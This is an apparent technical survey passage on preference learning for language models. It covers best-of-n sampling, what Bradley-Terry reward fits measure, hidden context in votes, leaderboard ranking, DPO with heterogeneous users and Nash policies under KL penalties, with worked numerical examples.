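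Best-of-n is similar to the best policy for win rate because the two have similar formulas. Since n uⁿ⁻¹ = n e^((n−1) ln u), best-of-n is exactly the policy that maximises the average of ln u with a KL penalty of strength 1/(n − 1). The best policy for win rate maximises the average of u instead, also with a KL penalty. Gui and colleagues therefore describe best-of-n as essentially RLHF with a transformed reward. Beirami and colleagues also found that the two policies have very close trade-off curves for a model with only three responses, where the assumption of continuous rewards fails.

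The result does not carry over to expected reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which the reference policy returns one of three responses, with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-n falls well short of the best trade-off between expected reward and KL divergence until n reaches about 50. The table shows n = 4, and the last three policies in it all have a KL divergence of 0.425.

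| Policy | Expected reward | Win rate, judge who never errs | Win rate, Bradley-Terry judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.086 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Best-of-four | 0.239 | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Best for win rate with a judge who never errs | 0.244 | 72.3% | 53.8% |
| Best for expected reward | 0.318 | 67.1% | 55.5% |

Best-of-four achieves almost exactly the highest possible win rate with a judge who never errs, but only about two-thirds of the possible gain in expected reward. The rarest response is far better than the other two, and best-of-four's choice doesn't depend on how much better it is.

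The last column shows a limit of Gui and colleagues' result. If the three numbers are Bradley-Terry rewards, all the gaps are below 1, so win rate rises almost in proportion to reward, and the policy best for expected reward is also nearly the best for win rate. Best-of-n is therefore near-optimal for win rate when judges rarely err, but it need not be when they err often. A constant error rate doesn't cause this problem, because it shrinks all differences in win rate by the same factor.

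Gui and colleagues prefer win rate because they argue that comparisons determine rewards only up to an increasing transformation, which changes expected reward. Comparisons are limited in this way if the judge always picks the better response, as their definition assumes, but under Bradley-Terry the vote shares also determine the gaps between rewards.

Developers who trust the reward gaps can use them to select a response with soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and returns response i with probability proportional to e^(r(yᵢ)/λ). This becomes ordinary best-of-n as λ approaches zero and the reference policy as λ grows. For a fixed λ, as n grows, soft best-of-n approaches the policy that maximises expected reward with a KL penalty of strength λ. The KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

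### When the reward model makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the reward model ranks responses as the judge would. In practice it only approximates the true reward, and as n grows, best-of-n increasingly selects responses that the model overrates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studied this problem with the goal of maximising expected true reward. It measured the reward model's quality by its mean squared error on responses from the reference policy, and found that best-of-n is generally suboptimal even with a well-chosen n. A more complicated method, which penalises large departures from the reference policy, does better in theory.

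*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for win rate. It defines win rate as the probability that the policy's response has a higher true reward than the reference policy's, plus half the probability of a tie. It measures the reward model's error, ε, by how often the model disagrees with the true reward about which of two responses from the reference policy is better, counting half when only one of the two rewards gives a tie.

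Best-of-n can make no response more than n times as common as it is under the reference policy. It can therefore make disagreements at most n times as common, and its true win rate differs from the one that the reward model predicts by at most nε. If the reward model gives no ties, this means

true win rate ≥ n/(n + 1) − nε.

With ε = 1%, the guarantee is 76% for n = 4, rises to 81% for n = 9 and falls to zero for n = 99. If ε is 1/12 (about 8%) or more, the guarantee never exceeds 50%, whatever n is. These figures assume the worst case, in which selection concentrates on the reward model's mistakes as much as possible.

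Sriraman and Block's main theorem compares best-of-n with any other policy π*. The comparison has to allow for responses that π* gives often and the reference policy hardly ever gives, since best-of-n is unlikely to draw them. For any number M, let

X(M) = Σ max(π*(y) − M π_ref(y), 0),

which is the part of π*'s probability that exceeds M times the reference probability. Up to a constant factor, the win rate of best-of-n falls short of π*'s by at most

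n ε ln(1/ε) + X(n / ln(1/ε)).

As n grows, the first term increases because stronger selection exploits more errors, and the second decreases because more draws find more of the responses that π* favours.

They also prove that for any method that can only draw responses from the reference policy and look up their scores, there are rewards and a policy π* for which the shortfall is at least a constant times the smallest value of Mε + X(M) over all M. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n matches this lower bound up to a logarithmic factor, so no other such method can have a much better guarantee.

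The two papers are consistent, because a rare response can change expected reward greatly while barely changing win rate. Suppose that one reference response in a thousand has a true reward of 1,000 and the others are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model ranks the ordinary responses correctly but puts the rare one last. It then misranks only about 0.2% of pairs, and best-of-four still wins almost 80% of the time against the reference policy. But its expected reward is about 0.8, compared with 1.5 for the reference policy. Sriraman and Block show that a small ε cannot guarantee good expected reward, and that the earlier negative result does not extend to win rate because it relies on examples with rare, valuable responses. If every response is either right or wrong, win rate is one half plus half the gain in accuracy. Maximising reward then also maximises win rate, and both papers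 find a well-tuned best-of-n optimal.

The theorems apply only when a true reward settles every comparison. They extend the guarantee to other opponents that are close enough to the reference policy, but not to judges who choose at random between responses with similar rewards.

To stop performance from falling as n grows, Sriraman and Block propose fixing a number M, drawing n responses and returning a random one from the best n/M. With M = 10 and n = 100, this means picking at random from the top ten. However large n is, no response then becomes much more than M times as common, and the bound on the shortfall becomes X(M) + Mε + 1/n, up to a constant.

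This protection requires a larger KL divergence for the same win rate. Beirami and colleagues analyse a procedure that keeps drawing until a response passes a reward threshold, which produces the same distribution as Sriraman and Block's method with unlimited draws. Choosing from the top tenth wins 95% of the time with a KL divergence of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Best-of-19 also wins 95% of the time, with a KL divergence of 2.00, but it makes some responses up to 19 times as common, compared with 10 times for the top tenth. Best-of-n is therefore better if KL divergence is the right measure of how much a policy has changed, and choosing from the top tenth is better if the main danger is a reward model that badly overrates a few responses.

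### Estimating the win rate from recorded votes

Choosing n well requires knowing the true win rate, which cannot be calculated from the reward model's scores. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate it from votes on ordinary reference responses. The paper defines the win rate in the usual way, as an average of preference probabilities, which need not follow Bradley-Terry or come from any reward.

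Suppose people have compared pairs of independent draws from the reference policy. A developer can use their votes to estimate the win rate of best-of-n against the reference policy, by taking a weighted average of the votes for the first response in each pair. The weight depends on that response's rank u, the fraction of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower. If the response is individually rare, best-of-n returns it about n uⁿ⁻¹ times as often as the reference policy does, and this ratio is the weight. With n = 4, a vote on a response of rank 0.9 gets a weight of 2.9, and a vote on one of rank 0.5 gets 0.5. The developer can estimate the rank by drawing more responses to the prompt and counting how many score lower.

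A fitted preference model can make the estimate more precise. The method takes the model's predicted win rate and adds the weighted average of the model's errors on the recorded votes. Even if the model wrongly assumes Bradley-Terry, this correction removes the resulting bias in large samples.

Their experiments measured accuracy on school mathematics problems, not preferences. With one reward model, returning the highest-scoring of 256 responses raised the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B by 4.2 percentage points but lowered that of Qwen3.5-4B by 1.5, even though the average score of the selected response kept rising. With a better reward model, accuracy rose for all three language models tested. The estimates are less reliable when n is large, because they depend on the few recorded responses that rank highest. At n = 256, the 3,973 recorded answers carried about as much information as 25 equally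 weighted ones.

### Training a model on ranks

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses for every answer a user sees. Gui and colleagues avoid this by training a model to match the best-of-n distribution, using the best and worst of n responses as examples. *BOND* also trains a model to match that distribution.

Another option is to use the rank itself as the reward. Matrenok and colleagues do this for a model whose users will draw k responses and keep the best, for example by running k programs against a set of tests. The objective is the average rank of the best of k responses, minus a KL penalty of strength τ. Let v be the share of the trained policy's responses with a reference rank of at most u. The best policy then multiplies the reference probability of a response with rank u by

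C + vᵏ/τ,

where the constant C makes the probabilities sum to 1. With k = 1, this is the exponential solution with rank as the score.

With τ = 0.25 and k = 1, the lowest-ranked responses keep 7% of their reference probability, and the highest-ranked become 4.1 times as common. With k = 4, the lowest-ranked keep 66% and the highest-ranked become 4.7 times as common. A poor response does little harm if the user will discard it, so the policy can keep more variety. The factor that multiplies each response's reference probability depends on the prompt only through the response's rank. A developer can estimate the ranks once, before training, from a fixed set of reference responses.

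## What does a fitted reward measure when the Bradley-Terry model is false?

Developers usually fit rewards to votes with the Bradley-Terry loss, which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes as still a standard component of reward models that output a single number. The fit produces rewards even when the votes don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under certain conditions, those rewards still rank responses by how often each one wins against the responses in the data.

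### When a best fit exists

Unanimous votes can push the best-fitting rewards infinitely far apart. Lester Ford gave the exact condition for a finite fit in 1957. Draw an arrow from one item to another if the first has beaten the second at least once. A finite best fit exists, and is unique apart from the arbitrary constant, exactly when we can follow the arrows from every item to every other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) calls such a graph strongly connected. Comparing every item with every other is not enough, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out. If A faced B and C a thousand times each and always lost, no arrow would leave A, so there would be no finite best fit. But unanimous votes on every pair need not prevent a finite fit. If A always beat B, B always beat C and C always beat A,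 with equal numbers of votes, the best fit would give all three the same reward.

Data for language models almost never meet Ford's condition. A typical prompt has two responses and one vote, so the graph has one arrow and no path back. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) adjusts the win counts so that the graph is always strongly connected. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) instead adds a penalty of (λ/2) Σ r(y)² to the loss, which guarantees a single finite solution. With one vote for C over A and λ = 0.1, the fitted reward gap is about 2.1 instead of infinite.

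### Why the fit reproduces average win rates

Suppose that each comparison uses two responses drawn independently from the same distribution, in which response y has probability d(y). With unlimited votes, fitting maximises the average log-likelihood

Σ d(y) d(y′) P(y ≻ y′) ln σ(r(y) − r(y′)).

To find the maximum, take one response z and one rival y′. Let p be the true probability that judges prefer z, and let q = σ(r(z) − r(y′)) be the probability that the fitted rewards predict. The pair contributes p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), multiplied by how often it occurs. Raising r(z) slightly changes q at the rate q(1 − q), so the contribution changes at the rate

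p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q.

Adding up over all rivals, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to r(z) is

d(z) Σ d(y′) [ P(z ≻ y′) − σ(r(z) − r(y′)) ].

At the maximum this slope is zero for every response that appears in the data, so

Σ d(y′) σ(r(z) − r(y′)) = Σ d(y′) P(z ≻ y′).

The left side is the win rate that the fitted rewards predict for z against the data distribution, and the right side is z's true win rate against the same distribution. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves that the two are equal without assuming that preferences follow Bradley-Terry. The fitted rewards therefore predict each response's average win rate correctly, even though their predictions for particular pairs may all be wrong.

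The left side is also a strictly increasing function of r(z), the same one for every response. The fitted reward therefore ranks responses by their true win rate against the data distribution, which is their Borda score. An unrestricted policy that maximises the fitted reward also maximises win rate, provided the opponent is that distribution.

In the earlier example, response a narrowly beats b and c, and b almost always beats c. If the data contain all three equally often, the fitted rewards are 0.69 for b, 0 for a and −0.78 for c.

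| Pair | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| b over a | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| a over c | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| b over c | 0.99 | 0.81 |

Every prediction is wrong by about 18 percentage points, but the errors cancel in each response's average win rate. For example, the fit overstates b's chances against a and understates them against c by the same amount. It ranks b first because b has the highest average win rate, even though b narrowly loses to a.

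The fitted reward gaps are no longer the log-odds for individual pairs. For example, judges prefer b to c with log-odds of 4.6, but the fitted gap is only 1.47. The earlier identity between expected reward and expected log-odds therefore fails, and the fit guarantees only the order of single responses. If a policy must mix responses or is subject to a KL penalty, optimising it depends on the sizes of the gaps, which may not match the judges' preferences for any pair.

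The equality of win rates depends on the logistic curve, for which the slope simplifies to p − q. With Thurstone's normal curve, the best fit gives some pairs more weight than others, so the predicted averages need not equal the true ones. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) notes that if the curve has flat stretches, two items can have different fitted rewards but equal predicted chances, and recommends ranking by predicted Borda score instead of reward. The two rankings agree for any strictly increasing curve.

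### What the result requires

The proof relies on adjusting each response's reward separately, which a network may be unable to do. Suppose the network cannot distinguish b from c and must give both the same reward. The fit then depends only on how often a beats the others. This happens 51% of the time, so a's reward comes out 0.04 higher than theirs. Response b is tied for last, even though it has the highest true win rate.

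The proof also assumes unlimited votes, and it covers only responses that appear in the data. For any other response, the reward depends entirely on how the network generalises. Some rewards need more votes than others, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) finds that a target reward with large margins is easier to learn.

Finally, both responses must come independently from the same distribution. If developers chose only the pairs (a, b) and (b, c), the fit could match both probabilities exactly. The reward for a would be 0.04 above the reward for b, which would be 4.6 above the reward for c, so a would rank first. The fit would also predict that a beats c 99% of the time, when the true figure is 51%. Each response's predicted wins would still match its actual wins, but the responses would have faced different opponents, so the fit would no longer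 rank them by win rate against a common opponent.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' penalty preserves the ranking when pairs are drawn uniformly. Their condition for the best fit is, up to a constant factor in λ,

Σ P(z ≻ y′) = λ r(z) + Σ σ(r(z) − r(y′)),

with both sums over the other responses. The right side still rises with r(z), so the response with more expected wins still gets the higher reward. If some responses are rarer than others, the same penalty pulls their rewards towards zero more strongly, and the order can change.

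### The same judges, different data

The fitted reward depends on which responses the developers compared. In the next table, the judges' preferences between a, b and c stay fixed and only how often c appears changes, with a and b sharing the rest equally.

| Share of c in the data | Fitted reward of b minus that of a | Predicted chance that b beats a |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.02 | 0.495 |
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.515 |
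| 33% | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 2.43 | 0.92 |

The true chance that b beats a stays at 0.49. The order changes when c's share passes 1/49, which is also when b becomes the better choice against an opponent.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves that some change of this kind is always possible when Bradley-Terry fails. Suppose the fit gives the wrong probability that y is preferred to y′. If we halve the frequency of every response except y′, and raise the frequency of y′ to compensate, y′ counts for more in y's average win rate. The old fit matched the old average, but its error on y against y′ now has more weight, so it predicts the new average wrongly. A new fit must match the new average, so it must have different rewards.

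This matters most when developers repeat RLHF in rounds. The reward model from the first round ranks responses by their win rate against the first policy. Once training has removed that policy's worst answers, a response that mainly beat those answers may win less often than its reward implies. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* argues that developers must then relearn the reward completely. It recommends instead a preference model, a network that reads both responses and estimates the probability that one beats the other. With limited data, that estimate still depends on how often each pair appears, because the network will be more accurate on the kinds of pairs it was trained on. The dependence disappears with unlimited data and a flexible enough network.

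### Hidden context

Bradley-Terry often fails because votes depend on something that isn't in the reward model's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this hidden context, and it may be the voter's identity, the instructions they received or a passing mood. The paper assumes that each voter has a utility for each response and votes for the response with the higher utility. Averaging the votes over the hidden context gives the preference probabilities, so the fitted reward again ranks responses by Borda score.

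Their main example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose one unit of utility from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Showing the information then raises average utility by 3.2 units. But 80% of votes go against it, so its fitted reward is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 lower than the alternative's.

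Votes don't record how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is its percentile among the available responses, averaged over the hidden context. If 80% of people place a response at the 90th percentile and the other 20% place it at the 10th, its score is 0.74, whether the 20% would be mildly annoyed or badly harmed. They do not treat this as purely a defect, because a method that gave full weight to extreme utilities could let a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

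The fitted reward does rank responses by average utility under two conditions. First, the hidden context must make each response's utility vary around its average independently of the others and with the same distribution. Second, any gap in average utility must make the response with the higher average more likely to be preferred. Thurstone's model meets both conditions. The Pell Grant example does not, because people disagree much more about the grant than about ordinary content.

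The fit can fail to rank responses by average utility even when majorities always favour the response with the higher average. In another of their examples, 60% of people value one response at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value a second at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values a third at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. In every pair, most people choose the response with the higher average. But the second response has a Borda score of 0.60 and the first has 0.57, so the fit ranks the second one first.

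No other way of analysing the same votes can solve the problem in general. Suppose response a is worth 0 to everyone, while b is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the others. On average, b is better by 1. If instead b is worth 1 to half of them and −3 to the others, a is better by 1 on average. The votes split evenly in both cases, so an algorithm that uses only the votes must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one.

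In a synthetic experiment, the rewards learned by standard fitting closely followed the Borda score. The options were numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 had utility equal to its value, and an option of 0.8 or more had utility of either twice its value or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. Average utility therefore rises steadily up to 1, but the Borda score rises to 0.9 for options just below 0.8 and drops to 0.45 at 0.8, because the higher options lose to nearly every option below 0.8 half the time. The option with the highest average utility has a Borda score of 0.55, the same as an option with utility 0.45.

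To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response. One version outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the other outputs probabilities for a fixed set of scores. They calculate what fraction of the variation in scores comes from differences between responses, and attribute the rest to hidden context. They test this on Anthropic's data, in which people had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness.

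| Training data | Explained variance, normal version | Explained variance, fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detect the conflict between the two instructions without labels identifying the instructions. The absolute figures are harder to interpret. A value of 0.53 indicates mixed objectives in one column and a single objective in the other, so a developer with only one dataset could not tell which case applied.

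The conflict also affected safety. The researchers gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs. This failure rate was 4% for a model trained on harmlessness and 25% for one trained on both, but the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Scoring each response by the lowest 1% of its distribution, instead of its mean, reduced the failure rate of the fixed-scores version from 32% to 13% without lowering its accuracy on helpfulness. The normal-distribution version improved less, from 31% to 20%, and lost two points of accuracy. These tests involved only reward models, so they do not show how a policy trained on the cautious scores would behave.

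*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* develops a similar method, in which a language model gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The paper reports accuracy 2.9% to 7.4% higher than earlier reward models on standard benchmarks. It argues that a distribution with several peaks can represent disagreement between annotators, which a single Bradley-Terry reward cannot.

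Borda scores also give annotators a reason to vote dishonestly. Someone who wants response a to win can vote against its closest rival in every comparison, even when the other response is worse. This lowers the rival's average without affecting a's.

### Is the right order enough?

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that developers do not need the Bradley-Terry model, since choosing the best response requires only that the reward rank responses in the right order. The paper calls this order consistency and proposes a simpler method that aims for it. The method splits each comparison into two training examples, the winner and the loser, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict from one response alone whether it won. The reward is the predicted log-odds of winning.

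With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, the predicted probability for a response is its average win rate against the data distribution. The classifier therefore ranks responses by Borda score, as the Bradley-Terry fit does, and its ranking depends on sampling in the same way. The two methods differ in the size of the gaps between responses. For A, B and C, with uniform data that do follow Bradley-Terry, the classifier puts B 0.59 above A and C 1.84 above A, while the true gaps are 0.69 and 2.20. The smaller gaps don't affect best-of-n sampling, but they would move the policy slightly less under a KL penalty.

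Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that agrees with nearly all the votes must usually agree with the true order. The theorem requires agreement with more than 85% of votes. It doesn't apply when annotators make too many errors for any model to reach that level on new votes.

Their experiments covered more than 12,000 training runs, using six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Existing reward models simulated the annotators. They also provided the true score of the response that each newly trained reward model ranked highest out of 500. Classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, and their advantage grew as the annotators' error rate rose towards 38%. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of votes were wrong. With the error rate held fixed, classifiers did better at every amount of data tested, from 5,000 to 40,000 votes.

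However, the simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model, choosing the better response with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the gap in true score and β sets the noise level. The experiments therefore show that a classifier can recover an order more reliably from limited, noisy votes that follow Bradley-Terry. They do not test which method is better when Bradley-Terry is false.

Another experiment used comparisons between responses to different prompts, which standard datasets don't include. These comparisons improved the reward models substantially, especially when the two responses to a single prompt were close in quality. The benefit shrank when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten responses. A simulated annotator can compare a recipe with legal advice because it scores every response on one scale, but humans may find such comparisons difficult or meaningless.

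A more basic difference is that reward modelling has far fewer comparisons per item than older uses of Bradley-Terry. Sun and colleagues cite a leaderboard that compared 130 language models in more than 1.7 million contests, or over 26,000 for each model. Estimating a separate score for each of N items requires at least on the order of N log N random comparisons, but a typical reward-modelling dataset has only N/2 comparisons for N responses. A reward model works only because its network can use what it learns from one response to score another.

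### Leaderboards

Arena, formerly LMArena, runs the kind of leaderboard that Sun and colleagues describe. A user submits a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed language models and votes for one. Arena's published ranking software fits a Bradley-Terry model with one score for each language model. There are enough votes that the scores are close to the ideal fit, so they rank models by average win rate, which depends on the opponents included.

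Arena usually gives each public model the same chance of selection, but new and leading models may appear more often (Arena, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). To correct for this, the fit gives less weight to votes on common pairs. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which divides each vote's weight by the probability of selecting that pair, so that every pair counts equally on average.

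Arena says its scores therefore "remain unbiased" whatever the sampling probabilities. They are unbiased in the sense that showing one pair more often no longer changes the expected scores, but if Bradley-Terry is false, the scores still depend on which models take part. Suppose a, b and c are language models with the win rates above. With all three included and every pair weighted equally, b leads a by 0.69 units of reward, or 120 Elo points. If the fit left out the weak model c and its votes, a would lead b by 7 Elo points. Reweighting also cannot supply votes for two models that were never compared, for example because Arena retired one before adding the other.

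The correction also has a drawback. When Arena introduced its current weights in July 2025, the scores became more variable and more models were tied, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

The scores depend on prompts and users as well as opponents. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into contests partway through. These chats contain longer and harder prompts and more coding. Arena found that voters in them favoured the response on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so it added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry formula. Such terms can remove a known bias, but they do not determine what mix of prompts a leaderboard should represent.

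Haghtalab and colleagues show that even unlimited votes may not reveal who prefers what. They describe two populations that rank six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of people rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, there are ten different rankings. Votes between any two models split 60 to 40 in both populations, so a Bradley-Terry leaderboard puts a, b and c on top both times. Each person's favourite is among those three in the second population, but 40% of people in the first like those three least.

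## What if people disagree and no single reward fits them?

The Bradley-Terry model can describe every person in a group exactly and still fail to describe the group. Suppose that 80% of people give response A a reward 1 unit higher than B's, while the other 20% give B a reward 5 units higher than A's. If everyone chooses according to Bradley-Terry, the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers A is

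0.8 × σ(1) + 0.2 × σ(−5) = 0.585 + 0.001 ≈ 59%.

Yet B has the higher average reward, by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. A reward model fitted to the votes would put A 0.35 above B. It would barely reflect how strongly the minority prefers B, because the logistic curve is almost flat at a gap of 5 and a stronger preference would add almost nothing to B's share of the vote.

The mistake can't be detected from the votes alone. If everyone instead gave A a reward 0.35 higher than B's, A would again win 59% of the time, but it would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues had shown this kind of ambiguity for voters who always choose the response they value more. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that it remains when each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. According to Halpern and colleagues, only a straight-line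 relationship between reward gaps and probabilities would avoid the ambiguity, because the average probability would then depend only on the average gap.

With three responses, disagreement can also break the rule that odds multiply. Suppose half of the population assigns rewards of 0, 3 and 6 to responses a, b and c, and the other half is indifferent. The population prefers b to a, and c to b, 73% of the time in each case. Bradley-Terry would then require an 88% chance that c beats a. The actual chance is 75%, and it can't be higher because the indifferent half splits its votes evenly.

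### Average reward and what DPO maximises instead

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for different types of user should maximise the average of their rewards, because comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to all of one type's rewards changes none of that type's choices, but it can change which type looks worst off, so a rule that helps the worst-off type could pick a different response. The same addition raises every response's average reward equally, so the ranking by average stays the same. They prove that, under weak assumptions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards give rankings that are unaffected by such additions.

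The argument settles the form of the objective, but not how to compare units of reward between people. Under Bradley-Terry, the reward gap between two options measures how consistently someone chooses one over the other. A decisive person therefore has larger reward gaps, and more influence on the average, than a hesitant person who cares just as much.

DPO does not maximise this average. With unlimited data, it ranks responses by Borda score, as a fitted reward does, and the higher a response's score, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the reference policy. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the difference with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of reader.

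| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Readers prefer the medium summary to each of the others 50.3% of the time. It therefore has the highest Borda score, even though its average reward is the lowest.

In another of their examples, half of the users give y₁, y₂ and y₃ rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. Response y₂ has the highest average. DPO ranks y₂ first when y₃ makes up 2% of the responses in the data, and y₁ first when y₃ makes up 4%. With uniform data it also ranks y₁ first. Halving every reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes users choose more randomly, moves y₂ to first place, because noisier users' choices depend more on how large the gap is.

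They look for the same pattern in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people on how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. Treating political leanings as user types, they estimate that "not too likely" has the highest Borda score and "not at all likely" the highest average reward. This shows that such reversals can occur with real divisions of opinion, but the survey was about people's own plans, so it doesn't show how often reversals occur in judgments of text.

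### How consistent people produce a majority cycle

An appendix to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives three people's scores for three responses.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Person 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Each person has a clear ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. Persons 1 and 3 prefer y₁ to y₂, persons 2 and 3 prefer y₂ to y₃, and persons 1 and 2 prefer y₃ to y₁. If the three people choose according to Bradley-Terry, with the scores as rewards, each majority shrinks from 66.7% to 52.7%, but the cycle remains.

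Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings of three responses produce a cycle. They also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, for any fixed panel of three or more people whose rankings are drawn at random from a model with bounded strengths. With three people, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses.

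These theorems are limited evidence about lasting disagreement, because the cycles arise from a few people ranking a great many responses. In Liu and colleagues' model, the chance that a random person ranks one response above another follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so a large enough panel would reproduce the order of the strengths, with no cycle unless some strengths are equal. Most of the samples in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* had a Condorcet winner, so a cycle at the top is far from universal.

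### Why a Nash policy always exists

When the majorities form a cycle with no Condorcet winner, every response loses to some other response. A policy that chooses responses at random can still avoid losing on average, because a Nash policy exists for any finite set of responses.

To see why, let v be the highest win rate a policy can guarantee against every opponent. The opponent has the same responses to choose from and wins whenever the policy loses, so it can also guarantee itself v, which limits the policy to 1 − v. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the most one side can guarantee equals the lowest limit the other side can impose. Hence v = 1 − v, and v is one half.

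Voting theorists call the Nash policy for a single prompt a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Kreweras and its systematic development to Fishburn. A maximal lottery picks a candidate at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery has a positive average majority margin against it. There is only one, except in special cases with ties. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The three people above produce equal margins, so the Nash policy returns each response a third of the time.

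Adding an exact copy of a response does not change the other responses' probabilities in the lottery, because the copies share the original's probability. It can change the other responses' fitted Bradley-Terry rewards, however, because it changes what they are compared against. Halpern and colleagues warn that adding a response almost identical to the original can still alter the lottery.

### Three groups of almost equal size

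*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* uses a population with three types of people to argue that the Nash policy represents diverse preferences better than a reward does. Type 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 always prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 always prefers y₃ to y₂. Each type chooses at random within the other pairs.

The three types make up shares p₁, p₂ and p₃ of the population. Only type 1 affects the margin between y₁ and y₂, so y₂ beats y₁ by p₁. Similarly, y₁ beats y₃ by p₂, and y₃ beats y₂ by p₃. The Nash policy therefore returns y₁, y₂ and y₃ with probabilities p₃, p₂ and p₁. The next table compares it with a reward fitted to uniform data.

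| Shares of types 1, 2 and 3 | Highest fitted reward | Nash policy: y₁, y₂, y₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 32%, 34%, 34% | y₁ | 34%, 34%, 32% |
| one third each | three-way tie | one third each |
| 34%, 33%, 33% | y₂ | 33%, 33%, 34% |

Between the first row and the last, 2% of the population changes type. A policy that maximises the fitted reward switches entirely from y₁ to y₂, while each probability in the Nash policy changes by at most 2 percentage points.

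The Nash policy is this stable only because the cycle's majorities are large. If the three people in the previous table instead represent types of people whose choices follow Bradley-Terry, the majorities are only 52.7% when the types are equally common. With shares of 32%, 34% and 34%, the Nash policy returns the three responses 43%, 28% and 28% of the time. Once one type reaches about 38%, with the other two equal, the cycle disappears and the Nash policy always returns that type's favourite.

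A small change in preferences can also change the Nash policy completely without changing which response the fitted reward ranks first. In the earlier example, a beats both b and c 51% of the time, and b beats c 99% of the time, so the Nash policy always returns a. If a instead beats b 49% of the time, the Nash policy always returns b. With uniform data, the fitted reward ranks b first in both cases.

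### The Nash policy under a KL penalty

Under Bradley-Terry, the Nash policy without a penalty is the policy that maximises reward. A KL penalty ends this agreement.

In the penalised game, each player's payoff is its win rate minus τ times its own KL divergence from the reference policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves that this game has exactly one Nash policy. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, derive the condition it must satisfy, which for one prompt is

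π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(w*(y)/τ) / Z,

where w*(y), the win rate of y against π* itself, takes the place of the reward in the RLHF formula.

The next table adds the Nash policy to the earlier example with rewards 0, 3 and 6 and a uniform reference policy. Both policies have a KL divergence of 0.43.

| Policy | Reward 0 | Reward 3 | Reward 6 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, τ = 2.16 | 0.048 | 0.190 | 0.762 | 5.14 |
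| Nash, τ = 0.243 | 0.080 | 0.139 | 0.781 | 5.10 |

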